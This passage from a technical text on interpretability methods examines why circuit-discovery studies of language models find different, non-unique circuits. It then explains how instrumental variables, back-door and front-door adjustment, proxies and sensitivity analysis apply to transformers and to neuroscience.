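The low figures elsewhere are good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on individual MLP neurons leaving their natural ranges, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of activations that are each within range. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes for the silent, hijack and distributed versions, but at most 2.6 per cent for the in-range version. HPC also checks only MLP neurons at the last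 token, so it misses routes through attention or other positions.

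## Several circuits for one behaviour

Two research teams can study the same behaviour in the same model and publish circuits that hardly overlap. One possible reason is confounding by a shared upstream cause, which more prompts of the same kind would not remove. Another is sampling variation. A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so teams that use different prompts get different averages, but these converge as the teams add prompts. The third possibility is that both circuits would pass the teams' test even with unlimited prompts. The circuit is then non-identifiable under that test, and choosing between the two requires a stricter test or a further assumption.

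### Two circuits that pass the same test

Suppose a network chooses between two names. Let x be 1 when "Mary" is right and −1 when "John" is right. Heads A and B both output x, and the network answers "Mary" if A + B is above zero. If a researcher sets B to zero, the network still gives the right answer every time, and the same is true if she sets A to zero instead. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B have no component in common, but they give the same answer on every prompt, so testing more prompts cannot distinguish them.

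Each head outputs x whether or not the other is present, so neither is a backup. In the intact network, each supplies half of the sum. A stricter test could require a circuit to preserve the sum as well as the answer, and only the circuit with both heads would pass.

Now suppose a later layer limits the sum to between −1 and 1. Either head alone then reproduces the output exactly, as do both together, so even the stricter test can't distinguish between the three circuits. This ambiguity remains even though we know the effect of every ablation. Removing either head alone doesn't change the output, while removing both destroys the answer.

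### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Of all the subnetworks that could be made by deleting neurons and connections from the network, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. The next step was to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, but one neuron can have several interpretations. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are, it is an OR gate with a cut-off at 0.25 and an AND gate with a cut-off at 0.75. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

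They also worked in the other direction, starting from a logical formula for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both formulas they tried fitted perfectly, with 159 different mappings onto the network in total.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

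These counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit usually leaves it perfect, and the search counts both versions. The circuit test, like the lenient test in the two-head example, also requires only correct answers. But the two formulas have different intermediate steps, and interchange interventions did not rule out either one.

### Algorithms that fit any network

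Distributed alignment search normally uses a linear map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it.

The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer. Each activation then identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can look up what the algorithm would do after an intervention, then choose an activation that makes the network give that output.

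The experiments went beyond the theorem by showing that the maps could also fit networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for IOI that stores the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. When the map was a small neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on Pythia language models with random weights. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance on the task more closely.

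The flexible maps failed on test prompts with names that weren't in their training data, so testing on new names can reveal that a map has memorised its examples. Such tests don't catch every misleading result, since the DAS direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP passed one. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, but Sutter and colleagues have no formal argument that networks store information linearly.

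### How much a circuit changes with the sample

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample and examines how much that estimate varies. The researchers first patched each edge in GPT-2 small and measured its exact effect on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

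An average can be reliable even when results vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of only 1.6 per cent of the mean. But if a search keeps only edges whose averages are above a cut-off, a small change in those averages can change which borderline edges it keeps, and there may be many of them.

The researchers resampled their prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the circuit search each time, for three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 56 per cent.

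Changing the method could matter more. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of the search found a 28-edge circuit that disagreed with the model on 19 per cent of prompts, and another found a 10-edge circuit that disagreed on 20 per cent. Their reported overlap of 8.6 per cent means they shared three edges. The IOI circuits in the same model also overlapped little, but each disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Because these circuits fail to reproduce the behaviour, their differences are not evidence that it has several correct explanations.

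Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since some of it may come from noise that better methods could remove. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, removed some of this noise with a method called CEAP. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves the input from corrupted to clean in steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. CEAP instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step. Suppose there are ten steps, and an activation rises from 0 to 1 entirely within one of them, where the gradient is 2, while the gradient is zero in the others. CEAP gives a score of 2 and EAP-IG gives 0.2. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

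### Different circuits for different prompts

When two teams find different circuits for the same behaviour, sometimes both are right about their own prompts. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The researchers also found that circuits for IOI and Greater-Than depended on the template.

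A standard search would average over all these prompts and return one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this procedure never checks whether the model processes every example the same way. The average might therefore combine two circuits or mostly reflect the one with larger effects.

The 2026 study by Méloux and colleagues seems to contradict this, because the circuits still overlapped by 80 per cent after the prompts were paraphrased, more than after resampling. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates, and they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Circuits for single prompts are noisier, but noise alone would not group them by template.

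### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits for the same task. Their program selects edges by gradient descent, sets all others to zero, and adds a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of these sizes would share. Twenty circuits found by the program had only 11 edges in common.

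They conclude that the intact model contains several mechanisms for IOI that are active at the same time, rather than backups that become active only after damage. Their results make it doubtful that these mechanisms are separate. Deleting the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 per cent. A self-sufficient second mechanism should have kept working, unless the other remaining edges interfered with it. Another possibility is that the shared edges are essential. The 11 edges common to all twenty circuits can alone solve over 90 per cent of IOI prompts. The search favours such edges because it also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task.

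From those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues extracted a three-edge circuit that gets 86.7 per cent of prompts right. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the right name in the intact model. The wiring suggests an explanation. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head should attend about equally to every token. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt, so the head would lower that name's logit more than the right name's. If so, zero ablation lets the three-edge circuit solve the task in a way that the intact model doesn't.

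When the researchers prohibited all three edges, their search found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but it still found good circuits for each order of the names separately. The three edges therefore seem necessary only when one circuit has to handle both orders.

How much the circuits differ also depends on how strict the test is. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when circuits only had to give the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. As in the two-head example, the stricter test ruled out some of the alternatives.

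### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits by their performance as well as their edges, because comparing edges alone can't show whether two circuits compute the same thing. The task is to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. The researchers sorted tokens into four groups by how common they were in the training data and added a fifth, mixed condition. They then extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

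Circuits for copying rare and common tokens had different edges, but in the largest model, most of the difference came from repeating the search on new samples. Two circuits from the same condition overlapped by only 38.5 per cent on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different conditions. The different edges are therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common tokens differently.

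The researchers then added the edges found in only one condition to those common to all five. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Circuits from repeated samples also worked equally well on one another's data. The researchers conclude that their search selects different subgraphs that perform the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

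Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches the opposite conclusion for IOI in GPT-2 small. He varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- how to score edges
- how to ablate them
- where the corrupted activations come from
- how to evaluate the circuit
- how strict the size threshold is
- which version of the prompts to use
- which random seed selects them

Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations of options, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its edges.

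Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act. About 48 per cent of the statements placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 per cent in late layers. Circuit size explains some of this disagreement, but the statements for two circuits of the same size still gave different layers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of the same size.

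He then checked whether the circuits answered the same prompts correctly. They agreed on 60 per cent of the prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and can't be different samples of one mechanism.

Kappa can't support such a strong conclusion. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. These small circuits are poor explanations, so their disagreement doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms. Among accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few mistakes. If two circuits are each right on 95 per cent of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5 per cent of prompts and have a kappa of zero. They could still share a mechanism and fail on different prompts because they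 are missing different edges.

The two studies used different models, tasks and search methods, and they also differed in which circuits they accepted. In the four larger models, every circuit in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy, while Mahale's collection includes many that barely work. His results still show that analysts who make defensible choices can publish contradictory accounts of where a behaviour is located. Fixing one choice would not prevent this, since holding even the most influential one, the evaluation measure, constant reduced the share of conflicting statements only from 73 to 59 per cent.

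### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests whether a group of neurons that changes an answer is the only group that can. It selects 12 neurons at a time and measures the effect of intervening on each of their 4,096 subsets.

His first experiment shows how a group of neurons can look important for the wrong reason. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The drop also appeared on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the lead changed by 1 per cent at most, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. Zero ablation removed a constant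 that the model relied on, so it gave no evidence that the neurons stored anything about a particular city.

The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question about who the main character is. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer more probable than the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never had this effect. Patching the 12 neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect was general disruption.

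The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's original lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data.

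A threshold could produce this pattern without any separate mechanisms. Suppose that patching any one of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 logit, and that these effects add up. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, so the group contains three non-overlapping sets that each change it. If the lead is 6.5, a set needs seven neurons, and two sets of seven can't fit into 12 without overlapping. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. The real effects were close enough to additive to make this explanation plausible, although the effect of patching a subset was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

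Yavuz searched only within neurons that he had already selected for their effects. A large lead may therefore hide alternatives elsewhere in the model.

### Redundancy, prompts or procedure

These studies support all three explanations, but for different circuits. Template differences best explain the two groups of agreement circuits. The search procedure accounts for much of the variation in the copying task, where new samples changed the edges without changing performance. This requires some redundancy in the network, because several subgraphs have to work. The redundancy requires only that many small contributions add up to more than is needed to pass the test. It doesn't require two complete mechanisms, and the results of deleting whole circuits are evidence against them. In the copying task, removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero, even though other circuits with many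 different edges worked equally well.

### Which claims survive

A claim about a specified intervention doesn't depend on the circuit being unique. If patching 12 neurons changes an answer, that remains true even if patching other groups has the same effect. The same applies to other claims that state their conditions, such as that a subgraph is sufficient when everything outside it is set to zero, or that removing one edge from the intact model lowers accuracy by a certain amount.

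Researchers can't assume that the circuit they find is the only one for a behaviour. An edge in that circuit may be unnecessary because another circuit works without it, and the model may also use edges that the circuit leaves out. Low overlap between two circuits doesn't show that the model uses different mechanisms for two tasks or two kinds of prompt. To support that conclusion, researchers have to test each circuit on the other's prompts and compare the results with those from repeated searches on the same prompts.

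Méloux and colleagues (2025) suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control a model. This is reasonable for predictions and interventions like those already tested, but rival explanations can disagree about others. In the two-head example, someone who believes that A is the whole circuit will expect the network to fail without A, while someone who believes the same of B will expect no change. Deleting each head in turn refutes both, because the network still works each time. Deleting both heads then shows that either one is enough, which is a better explanation than naming one of them as the circuit.

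## Instrumental variables, adjustment and sensitivity analysis

Researchers can't always set a component's value directly and without affecting other components. A company may let outsiders edit prompts and read activations but not overwrite the activations. A perturbation may affect several components at once, as when neuroscientists stimulate brain tissue with light. Sometimes researchers have only a stored record of activations and outputs. Economists and medical statisticians usually work under such limits and have several methods for estimating an effect when an unrecorded variable may influence both cause and outcome. These methods replace the missing intervention with assumptions, most of which are hard to satisfy inside a transformer.

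### What an instrument does

An instrumental variable is a source of variation that moves the cause, reaches the outcome only through it and shares no cause with the outcome. Economists call these three conditions relevance, exclusion and independence. Suppose that a component's activation A depends on an instrument Z and on an unrecorded signal U, which also affects the output Y by another route:

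A = Z + U,  Y = 2A + 3U.

Z and U are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Raising A by 1 raises Y by 2, but a regression of Y on A gives a slope of Cov(A, Y)/Var(A) = 7/2 = 3.5, because A tends to be high when U is high. The instrumental estimate uses only the variation in A that comes from Z:

Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, A) = 2/1 = 2.

This is the right answer, and it doesn't require a record of U.

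If Z is either on or off, the same calculation is the Wald ratio, which is the change in the average outcome when Z switches on, divided by the change in the average cause. The division matters because many instruments move the cause only slightly. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, give the example of light that raises a neuron's chance of firing from 0.2 to 0.3. Only one pulse in ten adds a spike, so the raw difference between trials with and without light understates the effect of a spike by a factor of ten.

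A researcher can check relevance by seeing whether Z moves A. Data on Z, A and Y generally can't confirm the other two conditions. If Z also adds 0.5Z to Y by another route, the estimate becomes 2.5. If Z has no other route to Y but has a covariance of 0.2 with U, the estimate is 3/1.2, which is also 2.5. More data would make either estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true effect of 2.

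Weak instruments magnify these errors. If A = 0.1Z + U, the extra 0.5Z adds 0.5/0.1 = 5 to the estimate, for a total of 7. An ordinary regression would give about 5, which is also wrong but closer to the true effect of 2.

### Whose effect the ratio measures

In 1996, Angrist, Imbens and Rubin worked out what the Wald ratio measures when the effect differs from person to person. Jiang, Chen and Ding (2023), in *An instrumental variable method for point processes*, restate the result for a trial in which some patients ignore their assignment. Compliers take whichever treatment the trial assigns them. Always-takers take the treatment and never-takers don't, whatever their assignment, and defiers do the opposite of their assignment. Assignment doesn't change what always-takers and never-takers receive, so they contribute nothing to either difference in the ratio. If there are no defiers (monotonicity),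 the ratio is the average effect among compliers. It equals the average effect for everyone only under a further assumption, such as that the effect is the same in every group.

Prompts can differ in the same way. Suppose a researcher adds a word to randomly chosen prompts. In half of all prompts, the word raises a head's activation by 1, and each unit of activation raises the output by 2. In the other half, the word doesn't affect the head, but each unit of activation would raise the output by 6. The word's average effect on the output divided by its average effect on the head is 2, although the average effect of a unit of activation across all prompts is 4.

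Now suppose the word lowers the activation by 0.5 in the second half. On average, the activation rises by (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 and the output changes by (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, so the ratio is −2. Increasing the head's activation raises the output on every prompt, but the estimate is negative because monotonicity fails.

Researchers who use instruments often overlook that the result is local. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet, 2025) reviewed 309 studies from leading journals in economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. Of those that estimated the effect among compliers, 61 per cent made claims that suggested a different quantity. The difference can be large. In data on Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, enrolment raised the share of compliers who visited a primary care doctor by 19 percentage points. For the whole population,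 the same data are consistent with anything from a fall of 29 points to a rise of 42.

### Why the residual stream breaks the exclusion condition

No published study seems to have used an instrumental variable to measure what a component does inside a language model. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state their assumptions as econometricians do, but explicitly do not propose adopting instruments. The closest precedent is *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020), which concerns networks that predict human-named concepts and then a label. It predicts the concepts from the label and trains on these predictions to remove variation due to confounders. The case against using upstream perturbations as instruments in a transformer therefore rests on a derivation rather than experiments.

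Let a head read the stream x and write av, where v is a fixed direction and a is the head's activation. As an instrument, the researcher adds a small vector z to x, which changes a by w · z. The vector z also stays in the stream, so just after the head the stream has changed by

(w · z)v + z.

If a small change s in the stream at this point changes the output by g · s, the Wald ratio is

g · v + (g · z)/(w · z).

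The first term is the head's effect per unit of activation. The second is an error that arises because later components also read z directly. The earlier example, where the estimate was 2.5, corresponds to g · v = 2, w · z = 1 and g · z = 0.5. The error is zero only if later components don't respond to z or their responses cancel. Other heads in the same layer also read z, and their responses add more errors.

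Edits to the prompt have the same flaw. In the earlier patching illustration, head 9.9 accounted for 2.1 units of the 7-unit difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. If a researcher used the change of prompt as an instrument for that head, the ratio would attribute all 7 units to it.

A researcher can satisfy the exclusion condition by defining the cause broadly enough to include every route, for example as the whole stream after a certain layer at every token. But a cause with many dimensions needs at least as many independent instruments, and the stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions per token. Even a single head's output has 64. Suppose a head's output has only two coordinates, and Y rises by 2 for each unit of the first and by 5 for each unit of the second. If an edit moves the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1, a researcher who records only the first will again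 estimate its effect as 2.5 instead of 2, although the whole effect passes through the head.

Path patching can restore exclusion by sending z to one head's input while everything else receives the original stream. However, anyone who can do that can also overwrite the head's output. Patching the input is still less likely than overwriting to produce an unnatural output, because the head computes its own output from a slightly altered input.

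Several imperfect instruments can help in some systems. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and inference of a causal network with hidden confounding*, study networks of linear relationships, such as genes that regulate one another, with genetic variants as instruments. They prove that the effects are identifiable despite hidden confounders if, among other conditions, more than half of the candidate instruments for each variable are valid. For example, if five instruments give estimates of 2, 2, 2, 2.5 and 4, the effect is 2, because most of the instruments agree on it. This condition is unlikely to hold in a residual stream, where almost every upstream perturbation has another route to the output. Comparing estimates can still be useful there, because if they disagree, at least one instrument is invalid or the effect varies.

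### Light as an instrument in the brain

Instruments are more promising in neuroscience, where experimenters can often influence a neuron but seldom control it completely. In optogenetics, they make selected neurons produce light-sensitive proteins called opsins, then stimulate those neurons with light. They can turn the light on at random, so its timing doesn't depend on the state of the brain.

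The exclusion condition fails if the light reaches many neurons. Lepperød and colleagues simulated three neurons, A, B and C, where light stimulates A and B, but only B drives C. The standard method, which measures how often one neuron fires shortly after another, wrongly indicated a connection from A to C. The light is not a valid instrument for A because it also affects C through B.

Lepperød and colleagues propose using the refractory period instead, the short time after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again. A pulse that arrives during A's refractory period fails to activate A but can still activate B. The exact timing of spikes is close to random, so the researcher can compare C's response to pulses that arrive when A is ready with its response to pulses that arrive when A is refractory. Suppose A and B each fire after 80 per cent of pulses when ready and never when refractory. If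 C fires after 30 per cent of pulses whether A is ready or refractory, the estimated effect of A is zero. If C fires after 30 per cent of pulses when B is ready and 6 per cent when B is refractory, the estimated effect of B is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3 extra spikes in C for each spike in B.

This instrument is imperfect because a neuron is refractory only if it has just fired, which is more likely when the whole network is active. Lepperød and colleagues reduce this problem with difference-in-differences. They measure how much C's activity changes from before the pulse to after it, and compare that change when the neuron was refractory with the change when it was not. The combination outperformed standard methods in their simulations. They did not test it on real recordings because they knew of no clean dataset with known true connections.

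In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose applying instrumental variables to a whole brain. A connectome maps which neurons have synapses with one another. The effectome, as they define it, also gives the strength of each neuron's causal effect on the others. They would drive selected neurons with randomly varying lasers and record the neurons downstream.

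In a small simulation, two unconnected neurons shared a slowly drifting input. Regression showed a connection between them no matter how much data was used, while the instrumental estimate converged to zero. In a simulation of 121,327 neurons, the instrumental method was right on average but very imprecise, because it had to estimate so many possible effects. Only about 0.01 per cent of neuron pairs in the fly brain share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues used the connectome as a prior. This pulled the estimates for unconnected pairs towards zero and reduced the error at least tenfold. Enough data will still correct for a wrong prior.

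A transformer's wiring doesn't provide a comparable prior, because each component can read from every earlier layer. The weights show which components write in directions that others read, but few connections between components are exactly zero.

Treating a larger unit as the cause can make the exclusion condition more plausible. Jiang and colleagues use data from an experiment that applied light to a mouse's olfactory bulb in randomly selected trials and recorded the response in the piriform cortex, which also processes smells. They treat the activity of the whole bulb as the cause, so it doesn't matter how many of its neurons the light reaches. Their method extends the Wald ratio to spikes over time and assumes that any hidden cause has an additive effect on activity in the cortex.

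Strong stimulation isn't a substitute for a valid instrument. In *A Causal Inference Approach of Monosynapses from Spike Trains*, Saccomano, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) simulated light-sensitive neurons in biophysical detail and found that even strong stimulation left strong confounding, so it did not amount to a randomised experiment. One likely reason is that light adds current to a neuron without removing its other inputs, so a shared input can still affect whether the neuron fires.

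The linear example shows the difference between adding to a signal and setting it. If Z has a variance of k, regressing Y on A gives 2 + 3/(k + 1). Increasing k from 1 to 9 reduces the estimate from 3.5 to 2.3, but some bias remains because U still affects A. Adding a steering vector to a language model also leaves the original signal in place. Comparing runs with and without the vector measures the vector's effect correctly, but comparing runs by how active the steered component became would reintroduce the confounding.

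### Back-door adjustment in a deterministic network

Adjusting for confounders, as the apple survey did for diet, seems easy in a neural network because researchers can record every activation. If they record U in the example and regress Y on both A and U, the coefficient of A is 2, the correct value.

This works because Z still varies when U is fixed. In a forward pass, however, Z is part of the component's input, and that input determines A exactly. Adjusting for the whole input therefore leaves no variation in A, so overlap fails. Leaving Z out of the adjustment restores the variation, but Z must then affect Y only through A. If Z also adds 0.5Z to Y by another route, regressing Y on A and U gives 2.5, which is off by the same amount as the instrumental estimate. Adjustment in a deterministic network thus relies on a source of variation that satisfies the exclusion condition, even if the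 researcher never identifies it.

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, used adjustment to study which MLP layers are responsible for toxic text in two language models, Bloomz-1B7 and Phi-3-mini. They worried that a topic such as politics might affect both the activations and the toxicity. They sorted prompts into three topics, recorded the MLP activations and used GPT-4 to label the completions. They then weighted the data to remove the association with topic and estimated how much of the prompts' effect on toxicity passed through each MLP, without patching anything. Adjusting for topic spread the estimated effects more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz, and they concluded that toxicity is less localised than it appears without adjustment.

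This is weak evidence about where toxicity arises. The topics differed little in toxicity, with rates from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent in Bloomz and from 4.8 to 5.9 per cent in Phi-3-mini. Overlap also requires embeddings to occur in all three topics, but the topics were clusters of the same embeddings that represented the prompts, so each embedding belonged to only one. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that determinism may violate overlap. They compressed both the embeddings and the activations to 25 dimensions so that different prompts would look more alike, but this may have removed information that distinguishes toxicity from topic. Masking the MLPs to see whether toxicity falls would be a direct test, which they left for future work.

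Comparing a patched run with an ordinary run of the same prompt prevents confounding by topic, although Fotouhi and colleagues also argue that activation patching leaves the influence of topic in place. Topic can still affect the average over prompts, but only if the patch has a larger effect on some topics than on others.

### What recorded activations leave open

Recording more natural activations isn't always enough to determine what an intervention would do. The two heads with identical activations described earlier are one example, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version. If an intervention's average change lies outside the directions in which natural activations vary, researchers can't determine the size or sign of its effect from the recorded data unless they can restrict in advance how the output depends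 on the activations.

They then tested how much this matters for sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. To predict the effect of changing a feature, they used both a linear probe (a regression of the output on the feature's score at the last token) and the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the intervention begins). For features selected by a standard observational method, the gradient's prediction was typically 3 to 5 per cent as large as the probe's.

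When ablating a feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe did worse than a coin flip partly because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted zero for any feature that was never active there, and the scoring counted a prediction of zero as wrong. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's largest observed activation, however, the effect usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half.

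Guo and colleagues divide the gap between the two predictions into three parts. The first is an omitted-variable term, which arises because other signals change along with the feature in natural text but not in the intervention. The second comes from fitting a straight line to a curved response. The third appears when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts, as they can in an ablation. For steering, the first two parts were each about as large as the probe's prediction.

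The difference affects which features researchers select. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that ranked first on observational evidence barely changed the probability of "Turkish" in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but in every model and task they compared, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.

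### The front-door criterion

Front-door adjustment uses a recorded mediator in place of a recorded confounder. Suppose that A now acts through W, and that E is independent noise with a variance of 1:

W = A + E,  Y = 2W + 3U.

Regressing Y on A still gives 3.5. But regressing W on A gives 1, and regressing Y on W with A held fixed gives 2. Multiplying the last two coefficients gives A's effect on Y, 1 × 2 = 2, without recording U.

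*Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) lists the method's strict conditions. W must carry the whole effect of A, there must be no open back-door path from A to W, and there must be none from W to Y once A is held fixed. If half of A's effect bypasses W, so that Y = W + A + 3U, the method estimates A's effect as 1 instead of 2.

In a transformer, a single later head can't generally serve as W, because A's output stays in the residual stream, where other components can read it. The whole stream after a later layer, at every token, intercepts all of A's effect, but it also carries U, which opens a back-door path from A to W. A mediator that depended on A alone would avoid this problem, but it would be an exact function of A. Nothing like E would then vary W while A stays fixed, so the second regression would be impossible.

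Researchers have instead applied the front-door criterion to text. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model's written reasoning as the mediator between a question and its answer. This assumes that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning, which can fail if the question is still in the context when the model writes its answer, because attention heads can read it directly. *Causal Prompting* proposes a modified formula because the question doesn't vary as a treatment does in the standard one.

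### Proxy variables

A researcher who can't record a confounder may still have a noisy measurement of it, called a proxy. For example, a probe might give V = U + e, where the error e has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to everything else. In the original example, adjusting for V reduces the estimated effect of A from 3.5 to 3. This adjustment removes only a third of the bias because V doesn't track U exactly.

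A researcher who knows the variance of the error can correct for the error. Subtracting the error variance of 1 from V's observed variance of 2 gives U's variance, which is 1, and V's covariances with A and Y are the same as U's. The researcher can then calculate what a regression on A and U would have given, which is 2. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) extends this idea beyond linear models, provided the researcher knows how the error arises.

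Proximal causal inference uses two kinds of proxy, one related to the treatment and one to the outcome, and doesn't require knowing the error distribution. In the linear example, let V₁ = U + e₁ and V₂ = U + e₂, with independent errors. The researcher chooses b and c so that Y − bA − cV₁ is uncorrelated with both A and V₂. The solution is b = 2, which is the true effect of A, and c = 3.

The errors are probably not independent inside a network. Two probes on the same layer read the same activations, so whatever causes an error in one may also cause an error in the other. If e₁ and e₂ are identical, this calculation gives b = 3, no better than adjusting for one proxy. Probes on different layers may share errors too, because the residual stream carries information forward.

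The survey *Causal Inference with Complex Treatments* (2024) classes negative controls as a kind of proxy. A negative control outcome is a variable that the treatment can't affect but that shares its confounders. Transformers have candidates for this role by design, because a head in layer 8 can't affect anything in layer 3 during the same forward pass. If the head's activation predicts a layer 3 signal, the association can't be an effect of the head. This can reveal that the head shares upstream causes with other signals, but it doesn't show how much those causes distort the head's apparent effect on the output. The survey also notes that proxy methods need overlap, so determinism is a problem for them as well.

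### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

Without an instrument or a good proxy, a researcher can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In a linear model, the error from omitting U equals U's effect on Y multiplied by the slope from a regression of U on A. In the example, this is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, the difference between the estimated effect of 3.5 and the true effect of 2. If A had no effect, the error would have to be the full 3.5, and with the same slope, U's effect would have to be 7. If the strongest recorded signal has an effect of 1, a hidden signal with an effect of 7 may be implausible.

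*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) takes as its examples the Cornfield inequality and the E-value, which apply this reasoning to medical risks. Cornfield and his colleagues used the inequality in the 1950s to defend the evidence on smoking. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers and smoking is harmless, the true cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The E-value accounts for the confounder's links with both treatment and outcome. For a treatment associated with twice the risk, it is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A confounder could explain the association if it were linked to both by risk ratios of 3.4, but not if both links were weaker.

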